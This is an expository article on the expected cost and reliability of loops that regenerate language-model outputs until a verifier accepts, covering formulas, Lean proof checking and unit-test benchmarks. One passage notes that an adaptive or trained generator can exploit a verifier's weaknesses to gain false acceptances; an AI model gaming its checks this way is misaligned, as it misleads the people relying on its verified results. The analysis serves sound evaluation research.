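# The expected cost of generating until a verifier accepts, when the verifier makes mistakes

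## The retry loop and its expected cost

A retry loop produces a candidate answer, checks it, and tries again if the check fails. It ends when a candidate passes or when it reaches a limit on the number of attempts. Such loops are common around language models because a model usually gives a different answer each time it runs on the same request. For example, a model writes a program, and if the program fails a set of tests, the model tries again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this as the loop that real harnesses run. A harness is the software that decides when to call a model and what to do with its output.

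If the verifier never errs and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the loop takes a hundred attempts on average. Real verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Rejecting right answers makes the loop run longer, while accepting wrong ones makes it stop sooner, so a bad verifier can make the loop look more efficient.

Someone taking a group photograph runs the same loop. She takes a picture, checks it on the camera's screen, and takes another if anybody blinked. The screen is small, so she sometimes keeps a picture in which someone's eyes are shut, or discards a good one because of a shadow. She wants to know how many pictures she will have to take and how much she can trust the one she keeps.

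### The quantities

The verifier, or checker, is whatever accepts or rejects a candidate. For a language model, it might be a proof checker, a set of unit tests, a second model acting as judge, or a reward model, which learns to score answers. Seven symbols describe the loop.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the photographer |
|---|---|---|
| p | Success rate: the probability that one attempt at a given task is correct | Nobody blinks |
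| τ | True-acceptance rate: the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate | She keeps a good picture |
| f | False-acceptance rate: the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate | She keeps a picture with a blink in it |
| s | Acceptance rate: the probability that one attempt passes | She keeps the picture, good or bad |
| c | Attempt cost: generating one candidate and checking it | Posing, shooting, looking at the screen |
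| B | Benefit of delivering a right answer | A good family portrait |
| L | Loss from delivering a wrong one | Two hundred cards with the cousin asleep |

An attempt can pass in two ways. Either the candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it, with probability τp, or the candidate is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway, with probability f(1 − p). Adding the two gives

s = τp + f(1 − p).

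The false-rejection rate is 1 − τ.

The cost c should include checking, which can cost about as much as generating. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solve steps of an arithmetic task and then give a yes-or-no verdict on them. Providers bill by the token, a unit of text, and one verdict used 0.874 times as many tokens as one solution.

The value of f depends on the generator and the task as well as the verifier, because it is an average over the wrong answers that the generator produces on that task. Tests that catch crashes but miss off-by-one errors have a low f for a clumsy programmer whose mistakes mostly cause crashes, and a high f for a careful programmer whose few remaining mistakes are all off by one.

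### Attempts until the first acceptance

Suppose that attempts are independent and that each passes with the same probability s. The loop stops at attempt k exactly when the first k − 1 attempts fail and the next one passes. Writing T for the number of attempts,

P(T = k) = (1 − s)^(k − 1) · s.

This is the geometric distribution. For its mean, note that attempt k takes place only if all k − 1 attempts before it failed, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1). The expected number of attempts is the sum of these probabilities:

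E[T] = 1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = 1/s.

The number of attempts varies widely around its mean. At s = 0.01 the mean is 100 attempts, but half of all runs finish within 69 and about 5% take more than 300. A budget of exactly 100 attempts runs out before any acceptance in 37% of runs.

Going from attempts to spending takes one more step, since attempts differ in price (a long answer costs more than a short one). Wald's identity covers this. It states that the expected total of a random number of costs equals the expected number of them times their mean:

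E[total spending] = E[T] · c = c/s.

The identity requires that the decision to make attempt k depend only on what happened before attempt k. A retry loop meets this condition, but it would not if it checked the cost of the next attempt in advance and stopped when that cost was high.

The identity holds even though the last attempt is always the accepted one, and accepted answers may be systematically longer than rejected ones. For example, if s = 0.2, rejected attempts cost 1 and accepted attempts cost 2, then the mean cost per attempt is c = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and the identity gives 1.2/0.2 = 6. Counting directly gives the same result, since the loop makes an average of four rejected attempts and then one accepted attempt, for an expected cost of 4 × 1 + 2 = 6.

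A perfect verifier has τ = 1 and f = 0, so s = p and the expected spending is c/p. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to compare language models in *Cost-of-Pass*. They estimate p by running a model many times on the same problem with the same prompt and settings, and c by multiplying the average number of tokens by their price and adding any other charges. If a model never solves the problem, the loop never ends and the ratio is infinite. Erol and colleagues keep their comparisons finite by including a human expert's fee as one of the options.

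*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 trials of each, and included the cost of failed attempts in the cost per success. A success cost $0.127 with GPT-5.6 Sol, $0.131 with GPT-5.4 and $0.475 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Among these three, the models with a higher cost per success also had higher success rates. Dividing the cost only among tasks that a model solved in all 20 trials changes the ranking, with GPT-5.6 Sol dropping from first to third and GPT-6 Astra climbing from eighth to second. Cost per success is a suitable measure for users who can recognize and discard failures, but other users also need to consider how often the model fails.

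Both the retry loop and the problem of faulty checks are old. Rejection sampling draws random numbers with a retry loop whose verifier makes no mistakes. In *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, a talk first printed in 1951, von Neumann (1961) explained that one draws a pair of numbers, applies a test, and draws again if the pair fails. He also showed how to get a fair coin out of a biased one by tossing twice, starting over if the two tosses match, and otherwise keeping the first. At best half the pairs pass, and each pair takes two tosses, so c/s is at least 4 tosses per result. The literature on errors in the check began with factory inspection. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a doctoral dissertation, criticized the theory for traditionally assuming faultless inspectors despite considerable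 evidence to the contrary, and modelled both kinds of mistake. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, work with the apparent fraction of defective items, which is 1 − s in the notation used here. In their examples of plans that judge a whole lot by one or two samples, inspectors who pass defective items do fewer inspections and send out worse goods. Under a plan that sends every accepted item on to further inspections, the same mistake increases the number of inspections. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, note that the traditional theory and standards of acceptance sampling still assume perfect inspection.

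### What comes out when the verifier errs

With an imperfect verifier the loop still takes 1/s attempts and still costs c/s. The difference is that some deliveries are wrong. The loop delivers a right answer at attempt k if k − 1 attempts fail and the next is both correct and accepted, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) · τp. Summing over all k gives the precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct:

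precision = τp/s.

The delivered answer is therefore wrong with probability f(1 − p)/s. Zhao and colleagues prove both results, the expected 1/s attempts and this error probability, for a single step of an agent's task.

The probabilities of stopping at attempt k with a right answer and with a wrong one both contain the factor (1 − s)^(k − 1), so it cancels from the probability that an answer accepted at attempt k is right. On one task with fixed rates, an answer that passes at the fortieth attempt is therefore just as likely to be right as one that passes at the first. Allowing more attempts only raises the chance that some answer passes.

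Odds make it easier to see how good a verifier has to be. Among accepted answers, the ratio of right to wrong is

(p/(1 − p)) × (τ/f).

The first factor is the generator's odds of being right, and the second is how much the verifier changes those odds. The false-acceptance rate f has to be judged relative to p. If the generator is right 1% of the time, even a 1% false-acceptance rate leaves about half of the accepted answers wrong. For 90% of accepted answers to be right at p = 0.01 and τ = 1, f has to be below about 0.0011.

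False rejections do less harm than false acceptances. With f = 0, a verifier that rejects half of the correct answers doubles the expected cost, from c/p to c/(0.5p), but every accepted answer is still correct. With f above zero, the same verifier also halves the odds that an accepted answer is correct, because it accepts correct answers half as often and wrong answers just as often.

Adding the expected harm to the expected spending gives the total cost of running the loop once:

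expected total cost = (c + L·f(1 − p))/s.

This formula needs some care, because it gives no credit for right answers. A verifier that accepts everything has s = 1 and pays for one attempt, and if L is modest its total can come out lower than that of a perfect verifier. Subtracting the cost from the expected benefit repairs this:

expected net value = (B·τp − L·f(1 − p) − c)/s.

The bracket is the value of one attempt. Since s is positive, the loop is worth running exactly when a single attempt is worth making. A rejection doesn't change the next attempt, so if the first attempt is worth making, every later one is too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) weighs a benefit for correct solutions against a cost for false positives and looks for the best number of attempts. A finite best number exists only when rejections carry some information about the task, as they do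 in "Code checked by incomplete unit tests".

### Capping the number of attempts

Most real loops have a cap K and end empty-handed if nothing passes by then. The chance that at least one of K attempts passes is 1 − (1 − s)^K, and whatever passes is right with probability τp/s. Multiplying,

P(right answer within K attempts) = (τp/s)(1 − (1 − s)^K).

As K grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the expression rises toward τp/s. That limit is the precision ceiling, the highest share of correct answers that a given generator and verifier can reach with more attempts.

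Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula for a slightly different procedure, which draws all the candidates first and then submits one of the accepted ones at random. The two procedures agree because picking an accepted candidate at random is equivalent to shuffling the candidates and taking the first accepted one. Iyengar also bounds the loss at small budgets, showing that the success probability is at most K·f lower than with a verifier that has the same τ and never accepts a wrong answer.

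With p = 0.01 and τ = 1, the chance of a right answer at K = 10 is 9.6% with a perfect verifier (f = 0) and 7.7% with a lenient one (f = 0.05), a difference few people would notice in a small trial. At K = 100 the chances are 63% and 16.8%. At K = 500 the perfect verifier is above 99%, while the lenient one remains at its ceiling of 16.8%.

A cap also cuts spending, lowering the expected number of attempts to (1 − (1 − s)^K)/s. Dividing the expected spending by the chance of a right answer gives c/(τp), which depends on neither K nor f. Over many runs, the spending on attempts per right answer is therefore the same wherever the cap is set and however often the verifier accepts wrong answers. A higher f mixes more wrong answers in with the right ones without reducing this spending.

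### Why a lenient verifier looks cheap

The wrong answers cost money once somebody finds out about them. Suppose that every wrong delivery eventually comes to light, that each discovery costs D (the failed product, the time spent tracing the fault), and that the loop then starts again. Let V be the expected cost of ending up with a right answer. One run of the loop costs c/s. With probability f(1 − p)/s its delivery is wrong, and then there is D to pay and the whole thing to do over:

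V = c/s + (f(1 − p)/s)(D + V).

Collecting the V terms on the left leaves V·τp/s, since 1 − f(1 − p)/s is the precision. Solving,

V = (c + f(1 − p)D)/(τp).

An accepted right answer takes 1/(τp) attempts on average. Each attempt costs c and has probability f(1 − p) of producing a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Discovering that error costs a further D.

The table shows what happens as the verifier gets more lenient, for p = 0.01, τ = 1, c = 1 and D = 20.

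| f | Expected attempts before the loop stops | Share of deliveries that are wrong | Expected cost of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 9% | 102 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 50% | 120 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 83% | 199 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 95% | 496 |

The verifier with f = 0.05 needs about a sixth as many attempts per delivery as the perfect one, but 83% of its deliveries are wrong. Each right answer comes with about five wrong ones, which at 20 apiece add 99 to the 100 that the attempts cost with either verifier.

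False acceptances are even more misleading when the generator can never solve the task (p = 0). A perfect verifier would then never accept an answer, and the growing number of attempts would at least be a sign of trouble. With f = 0.05, the loop stops after 20 attempts on average and always returns a wrong answer. A task that the generator solves once in a hundred tries takes 17 attempts on average, so it is hard to tell the two tasks apart by the number of attempts.

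A lenient verifier can still be the better choice if a strict one adds enough to the cost per right answer. If the perfect check raised the attempt cost from 1 to 2, each right answer would cost 200, against 199 with the lenient verifier. A strict verifier that rejected half of the correct answers would also cost 200. With D at 100, the lenient verifier costs 595, far more than either strict one. The choice therefore depends on D, which is often the number people know least about.

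When nobody can undo a wrong delivery, L replaces D in the same expression, and the net value above is positive exactly when B is larger than (c + L·f(1 − p))/(τp). At L = 20, a right answer must be worth more than 199 for the lenient loop to have positive net value, and more than 100 for the perfect one.

### What the formulas assume

1. Attempts at a task are independent of one another.
2. The rates p, τ and f stay fixed from attempt to attempt.
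3. Whoever applies the formulas knows p.

Assuming independence is reasonable when a harness repeatedly sends the same prompt to the same model with fresh randomness. The assumption fails when the harness passes error messages back to the model, which many do because feedback can raise the success rate. Feedback can also raise f. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a generator that adapts to earlier verdicts can find the verifier's weaknesses, so that a verifier that does well on isolated queries accumulates false acceptances when reused. The paper gives a stopping procedure that keeps the expected share of false acceptances below a chosen level even when the generator adapts. For a loop that returns one answer, this expected share is the probability that the first acceptance is false, which is f(1 − p)/s under fixed rates. Training can increase the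 same effect much further ("A model trained on what its checker accepts").

The fixed-rate assumption allows wrong answers to the same task to have different chances of passing, since f is already an average over them. Zhao and colleagues state a version that uses only the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and the probability that it is wrong and passes. But the assumption does not allow one set of rates for a whole collection of tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the rate of wrong samples varied sharply between the states of a task, and a single pooled rate did not describe the data. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* likewise treats the false-acceptance rate as a property of the instance, high where the generator tends to make the errors that the verifier misses. Difficulty also varies between tasks, and "Formal proofs checked by a proof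 checker" works out how that affects the expected cost.

The claim about the fortieth attempt assumes that p is known, and this is the assumption that fails most often. If p is 0.01, a perfect verifier will reject 300 candidates in a row only 5% of the time, so someone who believed that value and saw 300 rejections should conclude that p is probably lower. With a fallible verifier, a lower p also means lower precision. Someone who is unsure of p should therefore trust an acceptance less after a long run of failures, even though the task has not changed.

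Measuring p is awkward because the measurement usually goes through the verifier. Counting how often attempts pass gives s. In the example with f = 0.05 the pass rate is 5.95%, nearly six times the true success rate. Rearranging the formula for s gives

p = (s − f)/(τ − f),

which recovers 0.01 from a pass rate of 0.0595 if f and τ are exactly right. It is fragile when p is small. Someone who took f to be 0.045 would get p = 0.015, and someone who took it to be 0.055 would get less than 0.005. An error of half a percentage point in f moves the estimate of p by half its value, and the estimated cost of a right answer moves with it.

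## Formal proofs checked by a proof checker

A proof checker is the closest to a perfect verifier of all those in use. Most of the work described here uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Since a wrong proof almost never passes, f is close to zero and the expected spending on a task is c/(τp). The loop may still run for a very long time, and the statement written in Lean may not be the one somebody wanted proved.

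### When the average number of attempts is infinite

If τ = 1, a single task takes 1/p attempts on average. For a task picked at random from a collection, the expected number is the average of 1/p over the collection, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average p. Suppose that half the tasks have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.01. The easy tasks take 2 attempts on average and the hard ones take 100, so the expected number is 51, whereas 1 divided by the average p of 0.255 is about 4.

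With enough hard tasks the average is infinite, even if every single task is solvable. The Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, makes this easy to see. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1), and a smaller α puts more tasks near p = 0. Averaging 1/p lowers the exponent of p by one, and the resulting integral is finite only if α is above 1:

E[1/p] = (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) if α > 1, and infinite otherwise.

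Three collections of tasks can have the same average success rate of 1% but require very different numbers of attempts on average. If every task has success probability p = 0.01, the average is 100 attempts. If p follows a Beta(2, 198) distribution across tasks, the average is 199. If p follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution, the average is infinite, although the loop eventually solves any task it draws.

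The simplest infinite case is the uniform distribution (α = β = 1), where every success rate is equally likely. The chance that a random task is still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). Attempt k + 1 takes place only on those tasks, so with a cap of K the expected number of attempts per task is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K = H_K,

the K-th harmonic number. The loop solves a share K/(K + 1) of the tasks.

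| Cap K | Average attempts per task | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 99.99% |

The uncapped average is infinite because H_K has no upper limit, but H_K grows so slowly that the average stays small even with a large cap. A cap of 100 keeps the average at 5.2 attempts and gives up on one task in a hundred. Raising the cap to 10,000 solves nearly all of the remaining tasks, at about 470 extra attempts for each additional task solved. The only reason for a cap here is to save money. There is a second reason when the verifier accepts wrong answers, discussed in "Code checked by incomplete unit tests".

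### How coverage grows with attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves, for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Two Llama 3 models wrote Lean proofs for 130 problems from the miniF2F benchmark. Their coverage kept rising with more attempts, and both eventually surpassed what GPT-4o, a stronger model, achieved with one. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. These models and the Lean test are long out of date. Provers now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of 7,559 Lean statements led by Google DeepMind.

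Brown and colleagues modeled coverage after k attempts as exp(a·k^b), where a and b are negative. For large k, the unsolved share then shrinks in proportion to k^b. A Beta distribution of success rates with α = −b produces the same power law. The formula fit most tasks well but the Lean problems poorly.

In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) estimated the exponent for other tasks as α = 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and α = 0.12 for a coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports. Both values are far below 1, so the average number of attempts would be infinite. Halving the unsolved share takes about 8 times as many attempts with α = 0.34 and about 320 times as many with α = 0.12. But these estimates come from 100 and 250 attempts per problem, too few to estimate success rates below one in a thousand well, so the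 infinite average is an extrapolation. Some of the unsolved problems may also have p = 0.

### Spreading a budget over many tasks

If hard tasks use up most of the attempts, it helps to postpone them. Meir and colleagues propose making one attempt at each task, dropping the tasks that pass, and repeating with the rest until the budget runs out. They call this rule Reset-and-Discard and compare it with finishing each task before starting the next.

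The rule works because a failure is evidence that a task is hard. If success rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a task that has failed n times passes its next attempt with probability 1/(n + 2), which is 1/2 for a fresh task and 1/3 after one failure. The next attempt is therefore most likely to succeed on the task with the fewest failures. Meir and colleagues prove that this holds for any distribution in which success rates vary between tasks. In the collection with rates of 0.5 and 0.01, finishing each task in turn takes an average of 51 attempts per solved task, while the first round of Reset-and-Discard takes about 4.

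To test the rule, they recorded many attempts at each problem and replayed them in both orders. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, a budget of 1,319 attempts solved 81% of the problems under Reset-and-Discard and 34% when the problems were taken in turn. Tripling the budget raised these figures to 99.0% and 98.3%. The savings were much larger on SWE-bench Lite, where solving a quarter of the issues took 922 attempts with the rule and 16,165 without it.

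Finishing each task before starting the next is a weak baseline, though, because few people would let a loop run on one task without a cap. Meir and colleagues also tried giving each HumanEval problem several attempts in a row before moving on. With a budget of five attempts per problem, the small Llama model solved 88.2% of the problems with single attempts, 87.3% with two in a row, 83.6% with four and 52.2% with eight. If the budget is large enough to give every task its full K attempts, the order doesn't affect the expected spending or the share solved. The advantage of Reset-and-Discard is that nobody has to choose K in advance or know which tasks are hard, but it doesn't help someone who needs a proof of one particular theorem.

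The same distinction applies to published costs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) evaluated AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and formal verification of every solution. From a success rate of 3%, the paper derives an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per resolution. This is c divided by the average p, so it applies to someone who tries many such problems once each and doesn't mind which ones are resolved. The expected cost of resolving a given problem is c times the average of 1/p, which could be far higher. Extra attempts resolved more problems, but 63 of the 68 remained open.

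Meir and colleagues prove that Reset-and-Discard also keeps its advantage with a fallible verifier, as long as τ is larger than f, and they simulated several error rates. On GSM8K with f = 0.08 and τ = 0.85, a budget of one attempt per problem solved 69% of problems with Reset-and-Discard and 52% when the loop finished each problem in turn, counting only correct answers. With two attempts per problem, both orders reached 94.4% and stayed there. False acceptances improved the in-turn loop's results at small budgets. At f = 0.25 and τ = 0.95, its score with the smallest budget rose from 34% to 68%, because a wrong acceptance lets the loop move on from a hard problem. With larger budgets, however, both orders levelled off at 90.3%, compared with 99.0% for a perfect verifier.

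### Correct answers that never pass

The proof for fallible verifiers assumes that the verifier accepts a correct answer with the same probability τ on every task, so a correct answer that is rejected once still has probability τ of being accepted the next time. Random false rejections like these multiply the expected cost by 1/τ, which adds 11% at τ = 0.9. For example, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had software tests that gave different results when run twice on the same code.

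Other rejections are systematic, and retrying doesn't help. Suppose two checkers both reject 10% of correct answers, on tasks with p = 0.5. One rejects at random, so each task takes 2.2 attempts on average. The other accepts every correct answer on 90% of the tasks and none on the remaining 10%. It averages 11.8 attempts per task with a cap of 100 attempts and 101.8 with a cap of 1,000, and without a cap the average is infinite. Both checkers have an overall τ of 0.9, so estimating the cost also requires knowing how the rejections are spread over tasks.

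Some CodeContests problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. When Brown and colleagues ran the benchmark's own list of correct solutions through its tests, 35 of 122 problems had at least one correct solution that failed. On such a problem, τ is the share of the generator's correct outputs that match the expected one. If the generator rarely produces that output, the task looks very hard, and if it never does, generation never stops.

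In Lean, a time limit can have the same effect. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares the costs of two provers on Erdős problems, but leaves out problem 125 because every attempt by one prover, h1, hit a Lean timeout, so its cost per success was undefined. A timeout does not show whether a proof is wrong or just slow to check. Updates to Lean and its mathematical library can also stop old statements from compiling, after which no proof of them passes.

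Systematic rejection is most complete when a problem has been mistranslated into a false formal statement, because no proof can then pass, however well the generator understands the intended problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, gave two provers 20 benchmark problems whose Lean statements were unprovable, and neither prover solved any. With corrected statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Such faulty statements are uncommon but not negligible. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found 16 among the 488 problems of miniF2F, and an audit in *Formal Conjectures* found 4 among 100.

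Reset-and-Discard limits the waste on an unprovable statement to one attempt per round, but it never drops the task. A better remedy is to let the generator also try to prove the statement's negation. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof, an automated prover, on both the statements and their negations, and the results mostly expose mistranslations. The loop can then end with a disproof as well as a proof, and a disproof identifies the statement that people need to repair.

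### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Mistranslation can also produce a statement that is easier than the intended problem. Accepting a proof of such a statement is the main kind of false acceptance left in formal mathematics. The checker itself also occasionally fails. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a proof appear to succeed without a full check by the kernel, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. A mistranslated statement is harder to deal with because the checker is working correctly when it accepts the proof.

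*Formal Conjectures* records a small mistake that made a definition impossible to satisfy. Somebody defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring coefficient number i to be odd for every i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are zero, which is even, so no polynomial meets the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials becomes trivially true, and any claim that one exists becomes false. Generating until the checker accepts a proof can therefore succeed with little effort on the first kind of claim and run forever on the second. Lean's arithmetic can lead to similar mistakes, because for natural numbers 2 − 3 equals 0 and dividing by zero gives zero.

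It can be hard to tell whether a proof benefited from an error in the formal statement. Aristotle, another AI prover, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it did so by exploiting a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but that the proof did not rely on it.

Measured rates of mismatch depend heavily on who wrote the statements and who checked them. The highest rate comes from raw machine translation. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites FormalMATH, a 2025 benchmark for which 60.7% of the Lean statements that compiled were rejected because their meaning was wrong. Human review lowers the rate but doesn't eliminate mismatches. *Formal Conjectures* audited 100 statements and found 14 unfaithful, which it treats as a lower bound. Of these, 4 were unprovable, 7 had shifted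 slightly in meaning without becoming easier, and 3 were weaker than intended. Only those 3 can turn a valid proof into a false acceptance. Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F, which researchers had by then used for years.

Ospanov and colleagues had one model translate competition problems into Lean and another prove the results, then compared each proved theorem with the original problem. In the pairing that scored highest on the test problems, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but the proved theorem matched the original for only 49.2% of all the test problems. Precision was therefore 63%, even though Lean made no logical mistakes. After they corrected the benchmark, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, which gives a precision of 94%.

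If a formal statement doesn't match the intended one, every attempt to prove it has the same flaw, and rerunning the checker or collecting ten different proofs doesn't fix it. Weakened statements also pass early because they are easy. Suppose that 3 of 100 statements are weakened and pass half the time, while the other 97 are faithful and pass 1% of the time. One attempt at each produces an average of 1.5 proofs of weakened statements and 0.97 proofs of faithful ones, so 61% of the acceptances are worthless. After up to 100 attempts at each, the loop has proved all 3 weakened statements and about 61 faithful ones, and the worthless share is below 5%. A quick proof of an open problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement, since real successes on such problems are rare.

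That reading needs a person, or at least a better judge than the automatic ones tried so far. For the translation model Herald, an automated judge approved 97.5% of the miniF2F test translations, while human reviewers approved 62.7%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for mismatches in a set of problems with known errors. It caught 91% of them, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect any result on an open conjecture by hand. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, and one careful reading covers every attempt at the task, so this check adds little to the cost of solving a hard problem.

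## Code checked by incomplete unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input they don't cover, so unit tests have a much higher false-acceptance rate than proof checkers. With tests as the verifier, a weak generator may never match a strong one, however many attempts it makes. Stopping after a few attempts can also be better than continuing, even when attempts are free.

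*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a bad program that tests can miss. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which is fast enough on random trees because they are shallow. It exceeds the time limit only on a large, deep tree, such as one long chain, which random tests are unlikely to include.

### Why a weak model may never catch up

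The main study of this case is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* by Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who posted it in 2024 and published the final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises, with the original tests as the verifier. A program counted as a false acceptance if it passed those tests but failed the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. Most models wrote 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was the strongest.

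Stroebl and colleagues left out 43 tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so τ is 1 by construction and the study measures only the effect of false acceptances. They also dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every accepted program from every model failed the extended tests, mostly because of a bug in how those tests compared large numbers. That left 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

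They then read ten of the wrong programs that had passed. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to whole numbers. The original tests did not detect this because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on empty input or ran too slowly on large input. In a separate experiment, wrong programs that passed followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

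Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those the tests accepted. With unlimited attempts, a model's score approaches the average of its precision ceiling across tasks. For many weaker models, this average was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

The odds from the opening section show when this happens. Suppose that on some task the weak model succeeds with probability p and the strong one with probability q. The weak model's ceiling is below q exactly when

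f/τ > (p/(1 − p)) / (q/(1 − q)).

For p = 0.4, q = 0.9 and τ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.074. If the tests accept 10% of the weak model's wrong programs, its ceiling is 87%, so it can never match one call of the strong model. Its ceiling rises to 93% if they accept only 5%, and it then overtakes the strong model after a few attempts. This comparison favors the weak model because only the weak model uses the tests. If the strong model used them too, its ceiling would be 99% at f = 0.1.

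Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. The ceilings of the weakest models are uncertain because none of their programs passed on some tasks. Cohere's Command Light had many such tasks even after 1,000 attempts per task. These are probably its harder tasks, so leaving them out probably makes its ceiling look too high.

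### Why the best number of attempts can be finite

A precision ceiling alone is no reason to stop early. On a task with known rates, as the opening section showed, every attempt has the same value:

τpB − f(1 − p)L − c.

It is therefore best to set no cap on attempts if this value is positive, and a cap of zero if it is negative. A cap in between, such as five attempts, is not the best choice for any value of L.

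A finite cap on attempts becomes best when p is unknown, because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard, and on a hard task the next accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model with two types of task, using rates they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. A task is easy (p = 0.87) with probability 0.58 and hard (p = 0.13) with probability 0.42. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so τ = 1 and f = 0.25, and attempts cost nothing.

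The tests reject an attempt with probability 0.75(1 − p), which is 0.0975 on an easy task and 0.6525 on a hard one. A rejection is therefore 6.7 times as likely on a hard task, so each rejection divides the odds that the task is easy by 6.7. The probability that the task is easy falls from 58% to 17% after one rejection, 3% after two and 0.5% after three.

To find the value that attempt k adds, multiply the prior probability of each type by the chance of k − 1 rejections and by the value of an attempt, then add the two:

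0.58 × 0.0975^(k − 1) × (0.87B − 0.0325L) + 0.42 × 0.6525^(k − 1) × (0.13B − 0.2175L).

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good (L = B), the first attempt adds 0.449B, the second adds 0.023B, and the third subtracts 0.011B, so the best cap is two attempts. The table gives the results for this ratio and three others, with net values in units of B.

| L/B | An attempt is worth making if the task is easy with probability above | Best cap | Net value with the best cap | Net value with no cap |
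|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6% | 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 27% | 1 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 0 | 0 | −2.12 |

At L/B = 0.7, the cap raises the net value only from 0.518 to 0.525. At L/B = 2, running without a cap loses more than half of the value. When L/B is below about 0.6, even a task known to be hard is worth attempting, so the best choice is no cap.

The formula in the paper's appendix differs from the one above in how it computes the chance of reaching attempt k. It weights the rejection rates by the updated probabilities of the two types, but the derivation requires the priors. This counts the earlier rejections twice and gives a 56% chance of reaching the second attempt instead of 33%. The chance is positive under both formulas, so the difference changes the total values but not the sign of each attempt's value or the best caps.

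In the same model, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct with probability 84%. This probability falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. If the loop runs without a cap on attempts, 72% of the programs it delivers are correct. Measuring precision by running each task once would give 84% and overestimate the loop's precision, because hard tasks, where fewer programs pass, have less weight in a single run.

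### How many attempts were best in the experiment

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best cap on attempts without assuming two types of task. They took 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, shuffled them 1,000 times, and recorded what a loop with each cap up to 200 would have delivered. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8, and delivering nothing earned 0. With a penalty of 4, the best cap was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. The scoring deducted nothing for each attempt, and any such deduction would have favoured stopping even earlier.

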